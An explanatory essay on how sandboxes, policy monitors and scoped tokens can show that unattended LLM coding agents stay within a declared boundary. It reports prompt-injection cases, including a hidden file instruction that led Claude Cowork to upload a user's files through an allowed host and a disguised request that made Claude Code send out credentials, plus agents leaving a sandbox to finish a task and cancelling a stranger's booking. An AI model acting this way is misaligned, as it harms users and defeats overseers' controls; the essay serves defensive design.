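# Unattended LLM agents in enforced sandboxes: what would show that their work stays within a declared boundary

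## Agents that run with nobody watching, and the claim to be shown

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete a file or send an email on its own, but it becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results to it. Programming is the main use so far. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the public interface to the company's Claude models.

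LLM agents now work for long stretches without anyone approving their actions. The people who run them usually rely on a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact, whatever the program tries. In its documentation for the coding agent Codex, OpenAI tells users that they need not rely on the agent's intentions alone, because they are also "trusting that the agent is operating inside enforced limits". In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) similarly promises that a set of prototype tools will run every agent command in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. Whether anyone can show that such a claim is true depends first on what it asserts.

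### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model can call, a description of the working folder, and the user's task. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

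The prompt grows with each pass, and a model can only take in so much text at once. Past a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so instructions from the start of a long run may reach later steps only in condensed form. This is one reason not to treat an instruction as a limit. Another is that OpenAI found its models worse at remembering instructions on long runs and had to train them specifically to do better, as reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

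The harness, or a program that the harness started, carries out every action the model proposes, so those actions can be checked without relying on the model to behave well. The harness is not always the best place for that check. A one-line shell command can start a program that opens dozens of files and network connections, but only the command itself passes through the harness. Sandboxes for agents therefore usually enforce their limits in the operating system or in the network path.

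Codex also describes its sandbox to the model in the prompt, including which folders it may write to, but this description doesn't enforce anything. Bolin notes that the sandbox itself covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic gives the same warning in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, whose built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the file tools. Anthropic says that this sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs. An agent described as running in a sandbox may therefore have tools that run outside it.

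### What changes when nobody approves each step

In an attended run, the harness asks a person before executing an action the agent proposes. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, Claude Code at first let the agent read freely but required approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. In an unattended run, no person approves or watches actions as they happen. OpenAI's Codex has a setting for this, called "never", under which the agent does not stop for approval.

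An unattended agent runs the same loop without permission prompts, which were the only point at which someone who knew the task's purpose could compare the next action with it. A sandbox does not make this comparison. In Anthropic's documentation, permission settings decide whether a tool call runs, and isolation restricts what the call can reach once it runs. Without the prompts, "the isolation boundary you choose is what protects your system".

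Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures come from interactive sessions, with somebody at least nominally at the keyboard, so they probably understate how long agents run in scheduled jobs. OpenAI describes models whose actions unfold over hours, days or weeks. People also approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%.

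Unattended agents appeal to operators because they can work at scale. iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company, keeps more than 15,000 code repositories, and each periodically needs dull work such as replacing a vulnerable component. OpenAI's *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories*, a customer story and so a promotional source, reports over 25,000 agent runs at an average model cost of four US cents each. Each run takes place in a remote sandbox and produces a merge request, a proposed change that a colleague can inspect before it takes effect, so people review the result instead of the steps. But the agent can also reach services outside the sandbox, including GitLab, Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud, so a run may have effects beyond the merge request.

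Asking a person about every step would defeat the purpose of running agents unattended. The vice-president of product at the software vendor Gearset argues in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?* that requiring a person to approve every decision cannot scale with the volume of work, and people who face many prompts soon approve nearly all of them. OpenAI also warns that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved, which would be a problem even for an attentive approver.

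### Effects, attempts and breaches

Suppose a company asks an agent to update an outdated library in one of its projects overnight. The company is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Before the run, the company writes down that the agent may change files in the project folder and download packages from one named registry, and may do nothing else. This statement is the declared boundary. The sandbox is the set of technical controls meant to enforce it, for instance by making every other folder read-only and blocking connections to every other host.

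- An effect is a change or disclosure that the agent causes: it writes a new version number into the project's configuration file.
- An attempt is an action aimed outside the declared boundary, whether or not anything blocks it: the agent tries to contact an unlisted website and the sandbox refuses the connection.
- A breach is an effect outside the declared boundary that actually occurs: the connection goes through and the website receives the request.
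- Harm inside the boundary is a permitted effect that the principal did not want: the agent deletes the project's tests so that the update appears to succeed.

Tool makers acknowledge the last of these. By default, the Codex sandbox lets the agent write in the project folder and blocks network access, but OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* says harmful actions are still possible. An agent could plant malicious code in the folder, and the user's editor might later run it outside the sandbox. The sandbox permits the write, and the later execution is a breach only if the boundary covers what the run's products do afterwards as well as the run itself.

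### Where trouble comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into three sources. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as telling the agent to get around an annoying check or to run a destructive command the user does not understand. Another is model misbehaviour, a harmful action that no one asked for. In Anthropic's view, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer errors but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid, so better models do not simply make misbehaviour rarer. Anthropic has seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task, and agents elsewhere also crossed their boundaries in 2026.

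The third source is the outside attacker. Some attackers use conventional methods against the software that runs the agent. Others use prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its principal had given them.

The categories overlap in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The attacker was an outsider in the scenario, but the instruction came from a legitimate user. The model did what that user appeared to want, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

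The main argument for limits outside the model is that they apply regardless of who or what tries to cross them. If credentials never enter the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can extract them from it. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, concludes that an operator cannot verify every action an agent takes but can verify the isolation layer. The argument is weakest against user misuse, because the user at fault may also set the boundary, and a sandbox enforces that boundary even if it is too wide.

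### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem half a century ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel. Its central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell contains the permitted operations, such as read or write.

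Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking.

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a hostile program can alter the checker, its verdicts are worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

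The report applies these requirements to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the system failed the second requirement. If the operating system itself is counted as the checker, it fails the third requirement, because it was between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long.

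Agent sandboxes can fail in the same way. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, has an agent platform that wraps each run in a sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, the run goes ahead without it by default, and the only sign is a warning in the job log. As GitLab puts it, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." Since version 19.6, administrators can make such runs fail instead. GitLab still cannot guarantee complete isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because the project then also determines which copy of the sandbox program runs.

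The component outside the agent that allows or refuses an effect is now called an enforcement point, and everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold is called the trusted computing base. A reference monitor is an enforcement point good enough to rely on. VirtusLab makes Anderson's third point about today's products when it says that elaborate frameworks are convenient but increase what the operator has to trust. Sandboxing moves trust from the agent to the sandbox, which helps only if the sandbox is easier to examine than the agent.

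### The confinement problem

A perfect reference monitor would not stop a program from leaking data it is authorised to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Even when the system prevents all unauthorised access, the service may harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data it legitimately received. Bad performance shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he required that *any* program, once confined, be unable to leak. That standard suits agents well, since nobody can list in advance what a language model will propose.

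Lampson sorted the possible leaks by channel. A program can write data to storage that somebody else later reads. It can encode a few bits in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. It can also use a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads the machine to signal to another program that measures the machine's speed.

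A confined program cannot leak if it keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this total isolation as impractical because useful programs need services from the system around them. His workable version lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined, and it requires the caller to determine whatever goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much information could leak.

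Agents do not fit these rules well. They keep notes and state from one session to the next, and Anthropic reports that the share of such persistent material is growing. They also need to make outside calls. Unless the model runs on the operator's own machine, the harness must send it the task and the contents of the files the agent reads, and Anthropic points out that a sandbox does not change this. For most agents, then, the model provider is one of the parties the principal trusts, even if nobody has written that down.

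### Three strengths of the claim

An operator who says that an agent "stays within its boundary" could mean any of three things.

1. No effect occurs outside the declared boundary.
2. No information leaves except as permitted.
3. Everything the agent does inside the boundary is what the principal authorised.

A reference monitor can support the first kind of claim. Let E be the set of effects a run causes and B the set the boundary permits. The claim is that E lies within B for every run, whatever the model proposes. The second claim is about what somebody outside can learn, which is Lampson's confinement problem. A list of permitted connections does not settle it, because a permitted connection can carry the wrong data and a covert channel never appears on the list.

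The third claim adds a set, A, the effects that the principal authorised for this task. A is nearly always smaller than B, because sandboxes restrict access by folder and host, while a principal wants a particular job done. No enforcement point can determine A from the system, because much of it exists only in the principal's head. The claim corresponds to Lampson's requirement that a service perform as advertised, for which he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. An agent is harder to certify than the programs he had in mind, because its specification is often a sentence or two of ordinary English.

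A case from Anthropic shows that a sandbox can enforce its rules and still let an attacker obtain the user's data. Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office work that runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It could see the folder the user had chosen, and its network filter let traffic through only to approved destinations. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the folder could carry hidden instructions that led Claude to upload the user's other files to that service, into the attacker's account. Anthropic's engineers write, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The filter had checked the destination, found it on the approved list and let the traffic through.

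The first claim held for the boundary as the filter expressed it, because Claude read a folder it was allowed to read and contacted a host it was allowed to contact. The second claim failed because the files reached a stranger, and the third failed because the user had asked for nothing of the kind. By the definitions above, this was harm inside the boundary, not a breach. If the boundary had permitted uploads only to the user's own account, the same upload would have been a breach, and the first claim would also have failed.

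## Stating a boundary so that a breach can be recognised

The Cowork upload did not count as a breach because the boundary named a host but not an account. To settle such cases, a boundary must list what it permits in terms a machine can compare with the agent's actions.

### Permitted tuples

A declared boundary B can usually be written as a set of tuples (principal, action, resource, condition), where the principal is whoever the agent acts for and the condition must be true when the action occurs. The enforcement point refuses anything that matches none of the tuples. An effect lies inside B if some tuple has the same principal, action and resource, and its condition was true when the effect occurred. For a reviewer examining a run afterwards, a breach is any recorded effect that no tuple covers. An unrecorded effect may be just as bad, but the reviewer cannot identify it, so the record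 must be complete and come from a component that the agent cannot edit.

A boundary's conditions can depend on more than the action itself. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint between agents and business systems. Its decision depends on the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the full arguments of the call and trusted outside information, but not on the agent's reasons for making the call. For example, a software release might go through by day but wait for approval after hours.

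### The overnight upgrade as a policy

In the earlier example of the overnight library upgrade, the principal on every row is the company's billing team, and the agent works on one repository, called "billing".

| Action | Resource | Condition | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Files in the billing folder | None | Sandbox file system |
| Write | Dependency list, lock file and source files in that folder | Not the tests, not the build configuration | Sandbox file system |
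| Download | The named package registry | Read requests only | Network filter |
| Send | The model provider's service | Through the company's own account | Network filter |
| Push | One new branch of the billing repository | With a token issued for this run | Code host |
| Open | One merge request | A colleague, not the agent, merges it | Code host |

In every row, the agent may do nothing after 06:00 or after its 400th tool call. Only the branch and the merge request remain after the run, because the company then deletes the sandbox's disk.

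In the morning the team can classify each entry in the log without asking what the agent was trying to do. For example, a push to the main branch is a breach if the code host accepts it and only an attempt if the host refuses it. The host could accept it if the token grants more rights than the table allows.

Deleting the tests, which the earlier, looser boundary permitted, is now a forbidden write. However, some upgrades require changes to the tests, and this agent cannot deliver those upgrades.

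### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps the program has taken so far, not on later steps or on other runs the program might have produced. Schneider derived three requirements that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. In what follows, OK(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable.

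1. Each run is acceptable or unacceptable on its own. A program satisfies the policy if OK(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce.
2. No continuation repairs an unacceptable beginning. If OK(τ) is false, then OK(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable at some finite step. If OK(σ) is false, there is a number i such that the first i steps of σ are already unacceptable.

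Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which rule out some identifiable bad event. The overnight table defines a safety property because a run becomes unacceptable at the first effect that no row covers. A monitor can therefore enforce the weakest of the three claims, that no effect occurs outside the declared boundary. Schneider shows that monitors working in tandem enforce all their policies together, so the file system, the network filter and the code host can each enforce its own rows. Agent sandboxes often block an action instead of ending the run, but adding that option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

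A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but some safety properties still cannot be enforced. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) generalises the point by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. The harness can enforce the overnight deadline as written by refusing every action after 06:00, but no monitor can ensure that the merge request is ready by then.

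An agent that does nothing stays within the boundary. Schneider makes the same point about a shop, where a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but cannot make the seller deliver.

The terms in a policy must correspond to operations the machine performs. To enforce a rule against sending messages, somebody must identify every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that these include "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For instance, a download request also sends information out.

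### "Only do what the task needs"

Suppose the billing team replaces the table with the rule "only do what the task needs", and the agent then tries to read a file that describes the invoice format. Whether the upgrade needs this file depends on whether the agent could produce a working upgrade some other way. It may also depend on whether the file's contents turn out to matter. A monitor can observe neither, because the first concerns runs that never happened and the second concerns the future. It also has no definition of a finished upgrade. A second language model could be used to judge the request, but its judgement would be an opinion that might change from one day to the next. If somebody works out beforehand what the task needs and writes it down, a monitor can enforce that, but the policy is then a list again, as the table was.

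Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this difference in *Lingering Authority*. His system for coding agents, PORTICO, starts from an explicit contract for one task. He defines an ideal relation, J, which holds when the task justifies a given permission at a given moment. A separate relation represents the rules that PORTICO compiles from the contract. PORTICO enforces only these compiled rules, and how far they fall short of J depends on the contract's quality.

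Part of what "needs" means can be written as a condition. In one of his examples, the agent may edit a second source file only on request and only until the tests for that step pass. In tests of such temporary permissions, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to use a permission after its step had ended. A comparison system with the same permissions but no expiry allowed all ten.

### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

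The middle claim, that no information leaves except as permitted, fails Schneider's first requirement. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain why using the example of noninterference, a rule that secret inputs must have no influence on what an outsider observes. Let T be the set of all runs that a system can produce. Their version for deterministic systems requires that, for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T that has no secret inputs and looks the same to the outsider. Whether t is acceptable depends on whether t′ exists, so t cannot be judged alone. They call policies on whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

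In the overnight job, the outsider could be whoever operates the package registry. The agent could request one version of the library when a certain customer's name appears in the billing folder, and another version when it does not. Both requests are allowed, so a monitor watching either run would have no reason to block them, but the operator could tell from the registry's log whether the name is in the folder.

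Tightening the sandbox can make a program break a rule that it satisfied before. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three arbitrarily. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that they must not depend on the secret. If the program is restricted to always output the secret bit, it breaks the rule, even though every remaining run was possible before. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs never violates one.

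Monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter safety property in place of the flow rule. One such substitute is "No network traffic after reading a file", which would end the overnight job at once because the harness has to send what the agent reads to the model. Less strict substitutes allow some leaks. The checkpoint that Millstone and colleagues built can remove a protected field from a database's reply before the agent receives it, but this guarantees only that the one value is absent from what the agent receives in that run. In four trials, the agent's final answer still contained an exact protected value that had never reached the agent, reconstructed from other information.

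The strongest claim is that the principal authorised everything inside the boundary. This is even harder to show than the absence of leaks, because a leak at least has a definition that somebody could test a design against.

### Who writes the policy, and in what language

A person can write the tuples by hand, an administrator can set them for a whole organisation, or a language model can derive them from an instruction. All three methods will leave something out, so how a policy language treats an action that no rule mentions matters a great deal.

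*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that allow or forbid a tool call according to the tool's name and arguments. One such rule might allow chat messages only to the user's own account. A language model writes the first set of rules, or policy, from the user's request and proposes changes during the run. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then checks whether the proposed policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. If it does, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A model misled by a prompt injection can therefore propose a wider policy but cannot put it into effect without approval.

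On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every policy expansion approved automatically. Human review of the policies brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so review would not take much time, but an unattended run has no reviewer. If the system approves expansions automatically, the boundary at the end of the run may be wider than the declared one. Only the settings that deny expansions or switch off updates keep the declared boundary in force. Progent also checks only the tool calls themselves. This works for a tool that sends one email, but much less well for one that runs shell commands, because the argument is itself a program.

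*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes the opposite default to Progent and allows any action that no rule mentions. Each rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user. Missing rules are more dangerous than in Progent, because they let hazards through instead of stopping legitimate work. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a robot agent, they reached 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so they rarely blocked anything harmless but missed about three in ten hazards.

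FORGE, the monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), lets the operator choose whether actions that no rule covers are allowed or denied by default. Its policies use Datalog, a database query language, and a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. FORGE also records which events may have influenced which, so a policy can block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. Every query returns a single verdict, and an operator can search the rules for contradictions before the run. The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, which Anderson also required, and if the facts it receives about the run are true.

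FORGE accepts policies that a language model has translated from English, but Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee the translation, because the model may drop a clause or add a rule that nobody asked for. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a similar translator for another policy language, reports that repeated runs on the same sentence can produce different policies, all of them valid. Handwritten policies can also be wrong or incomplete, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on such policies being correct and complete. A model's output is best treated as a draft that somebody checks and freezes before the run, since two translations of one sentence may differ on what counts as a breach.

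When several people write rules, B depends on who can override whom. Millstone and colleagues let the data owner set a ceiling, which the agent's builder can only lower. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, documentation from May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox instead merged the administrator's list of writable folders with those of the project and the user, so a user could add a folder that the administrator had never listed. Anyone who read only the administrator's file would then have had the wrong B.

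### The policy written and the policy loaded

During a run, the only boundary in force is the one the enforcement point has loaded. Anthropic publishes a sandbox runtime that can enclose all of Claude Code, including its file tools. If the settings file is empty or invalid, the runtime will not start. If there is no file in the default location and the user has not specified one, it starts with the network blocked and writing limited to a few built-in folders. The documentation therefore warns that a clean start does not prove the user's settings loaded.

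These defaults are mostly too narrow for the overnight job. The agent could not reach its model, and the team would find no merge request in the morning, which is annoying but fairly safe. The behaviour that Anthropic documented in May for Claude Code's built-in sandbox is less safe. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless the operator had changed a setting. GitLab's platform has the same default. In both cases, when the sandbox fails to start, the written policy is intact but nothing enforces it.

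A policy can also load correctly and then fall out of date. Anthropic's runtime protects certain files that could cause commands to run later, outside the sandbox. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so the protection extends to folders created during the session. On Linux it lists the protected paths once, at launch. That list reliably covers the top of the project folder, but it includes nested copies only if a shallow search finds them, and it omits anything created later. The same written rule therefore permits different writes on the two operating systems. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created.

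Some declared conditions are never enforced. The overnight table permits traffic to the model provider only through the company's own account. The network filter built into Claude Code, as documented in May, allows or blocks traffic by host name and does not inspect encrypted content, so it cannot distinguish one account from another. Unless the company adds a filter that can, nothing enforces this condition, and the Cowork upload would succeed again.

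An operator can narrow these gaps by having each enforcement point record the policy it actually loaded and by trying a few forbidden actions before the agent starts.

### When the specification is wrong

*The Sandboxing Manifesto*, a statement by the agent vendor NOFire, argues that a sandbox replaces the question "do I trust this agent?" with "do I trust this specification?" The argument has considerable merit because a specification stays the same from one run to the next, people can read it, and a program can search it for contradictions, none of which is true of a model's next action.

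A monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, including a mistaken one. Palumbo and colleagues state that if a policy omits a condition, enforcement cannot recover the missing intent. A policy that is too broad produces no sign of the error, because the monitor refuses nothing and the log contains only permitted effects. Automatic analysis can find rules that contradict each other, but it cannot detect when a rule contradicts what the team wanted.

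A policy that is too narrow can prevent agents from completing legitimate work. In tests by Millstone and colleagues, the checkpoint reduced the rate of breaches (protected data reaching the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change going through) from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although work that was both useful and safe increased. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. This loss is not inevitable, since FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on simulated airline customer service.

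*The Sandboxing Manifesto* favours policies that err on the narrow side, on the grounds that a missing permission "fails loudly" because the agent stops and asks. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, and agents do not reliably stop. After a refusal, Progent by default tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This often rescues legitimate work, but when the policy has made the task impossible, the same message prompts the agent to look for a way around the policy. Anthropic has already seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a job. A specification that is too narrow can therefore lead the agent to test the boundary, and the operator then depends on sound enforcement points as well as on the specification.

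The overnight policy should therefore include an acceptable way to fail. If the upgrade cannot work without changes to the tests, the agent may open a merge request that explains why. The harness ends the run after a fixed number of refusals.

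## Permissions and delegated authority

Two rows of the overnight policy cover actions that take effect outside the sandbox. When the agent pushes its branch or opens its merge request, the change happens on the code host's machines. The sandbox controls whether the agent can connect to the host, and the host then accepts or rejects each request based on the credential sent with it. If the company gives the agent an engineer's ordinary login, the host will accept anything it would accept from the engineer, possibly including a push to the main branch.

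### Reaching a resource and acting on it

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM, Amazon and others, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which is a matter for the sandbox, and what the agent may do once it gets there. CoSAI (2026) illustrates the second with a case that ABC Australia reported in August. A consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class for its user and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking service, and the service did not check whose reservation a caller was cancelling. According to CoSAI, the agent's authority specified which function of the service it could call, but not whose bookings it could change.

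The gym is partly to blame, because limiting a credential to the user's own bookings protects nobody if the server does not enforce the limit. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) therefore requires a check at every hop between the agent and the resource, and another at the resource. Operators who do not control the resource have to check the request before it leaves their own system.

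CoSAI builds each permission from a principal, an action, a resource and conditions, the same four elements as the tuples in a declared boundary. In its main example, an invoice-processing agent may submit a payment only if it acts for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. An attacker who misleads this agent might still get it to pay 4,999 to an approved supplier who is owed nothing. The rule limits each payment but not the total, and limiting the total would require an enforcement point that keeps a running sum of payments.

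Authority must also never grow when one agent hands work to another. If D₀ is the set of effects the principal may cause, and Dᵢ is the set that the i-th agent in the chain may cause for that principal, then D₀ ⊇ D₁ ⊇ D₂ and so on. If a service further down the chain cannot express the narrower limit, CoSAI wants the handover to fail. This rule stops a sub-agent from gaining rights through delegation that its parent lacked, but it does not limit what several agents can do together. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, they can leak the records together even though neither could alone.

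### The confused deputy

Most operating systems attach rights to accounts. A program running under an account can use all the account's rights for any action, without specifying which right it is using or on whose behalf. This is called ambient authority, and it causes trouble when a program acts for someone whose rights differ from its own.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. In the version told in UT Austin's lecture slides, titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also updated a billing file that ordinary users could not write to. A user named this file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file and let it overwrite the billing data. The compiler had authority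 from both the system and the user, and the check did not distinguish between them.

GNU's *confused deputy* explains that the problem can arise when naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants specific rights to it. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) tentatively traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a token for writing to the debug file instead of a file name. The user has no token for the billing file, so they could not designate it as the debug file. The compiler would use its own token for the billing file only for billing.

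An agent that runs under its user's login is in the same position as the compiler, but it has more trouble telling whose instructions it is following. The compiler received one file name from one user, whereas an agent reads text from its user, files, web pages and other programs, any of which may contain instructions. Suppose the agent reads a comment in the billing repository with an instruction to delete old branches, and follows it. The code host accepts the request because it is valid and comes from an account with permission to delete branches.

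Such a login is too broad even without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues point out that a person opens a record through an interface and chooses what to take elsewhere, while an agent with the same credential can collect every record it can reach. An agent asked to summarise one project's issues may hold a credential with read access to many projects, and the backend treats all those reads as valid.

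Capabilities solve the compiler's problem more completely than the agent's, because the compiler's programmers decided in advance what it would use each capability for. In an agent, a language model's output determines this during the run, and hostile text can influence that output. Without a capability to delete branches, the agent cannot delete one, whatever instructions it receives. It can still misuse any capability it does hold, so the operator should grant as few as possible.

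### Delegating the overnight job

The billing team could delegate the upgrade in five steps.

1. A small service outside the sandbox, here called the broker, requests a token for this run. The token names the billing team as the principal and this run of the agent as the actor. CoSAI recommends recording both, in separate fields, so that anyone reading the log can see who acted for whom.
2. The broker narrows the token to the billing repository, one new branch and one merge request. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has an extension for describing such specific operations. Some code hosts may be able to limit a token to a repository but not to a branch. The broker must then check the branch name itself, or the host needs a separate rule protecting the other branches.
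3. The master credential, which can create further tokens, stays with the broker. The narrowed token can stay outside the sandbox too if a proxy attaches it to the agent's requests on the way out. The agent then cannot leak the token, although it can still cause the proxy to use it.
4. The broker and the code host log each use where the agent cannot edit the record. CoSAI's list of contents includes the agent, its principal, the action and resource, the decision and the reason for it, the policy version, and an identifier linking events from the same job.
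5. When the merge request is open, or at 06:00 if that comes first, the broker revokes the token and any narrower tokens derived from it.

CoSAI suggests that delegated tokens last only seconds to minutes. An upgrade may take hours, but the agent needs to push only near the end, so the broker can issue the token then. A short lifetime limits the damage if revocation fails or arrives late. Revocation takes effect only after it reaches the service that accepts the token, and it does not undo a push that has already gone through. CoSAI says that two long-lived secrets, a static database password and a reusable network key, increased the damage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

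### Three ways to narrow a token

In OAuth token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693, the broker presents its token to an authorization server and receives one with fewer rights. CoSAI advises against passing the user's original token down the chain, because anything that receives it can impersonate the user. The final service cannot distinguish a token that was passed along from one that the caller obtained properly. An exchange also leaves a record of who asked for what, but the authorization server must be available whenever a narrower token is needed.

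Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, remove that dependence. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a keyed checksum, or MAC, over the token's identifier:

s₀ = MAC(K, identifier)

To add a restriction c₁, such as "only this branch", the holder computes s₁ = MAC(s₀, c₁). The holder then passes on the identifier, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀. The next holder can add a restriction c₂ in the same way, by computing s₂ = MAC(s₁, c₂). The service receiving the token has K, so it can recompute the chain and check every restriction. Someone with only s₂ cannot recover s₀ or remove a restriction.

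Some tokens let their holder add restrictions, so an agent could give a sub-agent a narrower token without contacting a server. But whoever narrows a token still holds the broader one, so the broker has to narrow the agent's token before it enters the sandbox. The issuer has no automatic record of tokens narrowed this way, which makes them harder to revoke individually.

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent whose sandbox let an attacker obtain a user's files, creates a separate token for each session. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives only the session token. This token has fewer rights, and an operator can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. After the upload incident, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to the company's service only if they carry this token, so it rejects an attacker's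 key. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other client. The overnight job needs the same kind of check on its model traffic.

### Does an agent need its own identity?

A token can name the agent as the actor only if the agent has an identity. CoSAI argues that every agent should have one, separate from its users and from ordinary service accounts. In one of its scenarios, an agent uses an engineer's credentials to change production settings, and the logs show only a shared identity. With a separate identity for the agent, the company can distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's and suspend the agent without locking out the engineer. It can also tie the identity to a signed record of the agent's code and model. If somebody swaps the model, the check against that record fails and the agent loses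 access to high-impact actions, whereas under a borrowed login the new model would keep the old one's access.

In *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority*, McGuinness argues for tying an agent's authority to the purpose of its work and enforcing it throughout the run. Companies already have mature systems for identifying people and software services, so they tried to treat agents as one or the other. But knowing which agent made a request doesn't show whether the request belongs to the job.

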